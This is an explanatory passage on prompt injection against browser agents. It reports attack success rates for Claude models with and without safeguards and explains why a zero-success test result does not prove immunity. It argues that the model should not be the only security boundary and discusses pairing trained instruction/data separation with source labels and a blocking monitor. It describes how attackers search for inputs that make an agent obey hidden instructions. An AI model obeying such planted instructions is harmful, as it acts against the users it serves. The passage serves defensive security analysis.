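Developers report large drops in successful attacks. Anthropic tested its Chrome browser agent against an attacker that combined many known techniques. With Claude Opus 4.5, 8.0% of attacks succeeded against the model alone and 1.4% with improved safeguards. On a later test with Opus 4.8, VentureBeat reports rates of 31.5% without safeguards and 0.5% with them. The tests differ, so the higher rate without safeguards doesn't show that the newer model was worse. In both tests, a good part of the protection came from safeguards added around the model.

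The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attacks in 129 browser scenarios succeeded against Opus 5, released in July 2026. On a broader test by the security firm Gray Swan, the attack success rate after 15 attempts was 2.0%, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8. Attacks succeed much more often against less protected models. *INFUSE*, a benchmark published in October 2026, found an average success rate of 19.6% against undefended agents.

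Zero successful attacks in 129 scenarios is an excellent result, but it doesn't establish that the true success rate is zero. If the scenarios were a random sample of attacks, a true rate of 2.3% would still produce no successes about one time in twenty. Attackers also look for whatever the test left out rather than choosing at random, and they can try again. If each attempt had a 0.5% chance of success, 200 independent attempts would have about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

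Security researchers therefore object to making the model the only boundary. Christodorescu and colleagues compare this to building memory protection on a non-executable bit that works only some of the time. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* reports that persistent attackers have repeatedly defeated models' training to separate instructions from data, and conjectures that they always will.

The conjecture goes further than the evidence, since past failures can't prove that every future model will fail. Hardware isn't perfect either, as Rowhammer shows. A developer can remove randomness so that a model gives the same answer every time, but it may still obey a hidden instruction. The more serious problem is that nobody can list the inputs on which a trained defence fails, while an attacker can search for them. By contrast, engineers can check a page-table rule without anticipating what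 an attacker will write.

Trained separation can also work alongside enforcement outside the model. Zverev and colleagues suggest combining ASIDE with systems such as CaMeL and FIDES. The methods fit together well because both rely on ordinary software to label each piece of text with its source. The developer could give those labels to the model, so that it attempts fewer harmful actions, and to a monitor that blocks the ones it still attempts.
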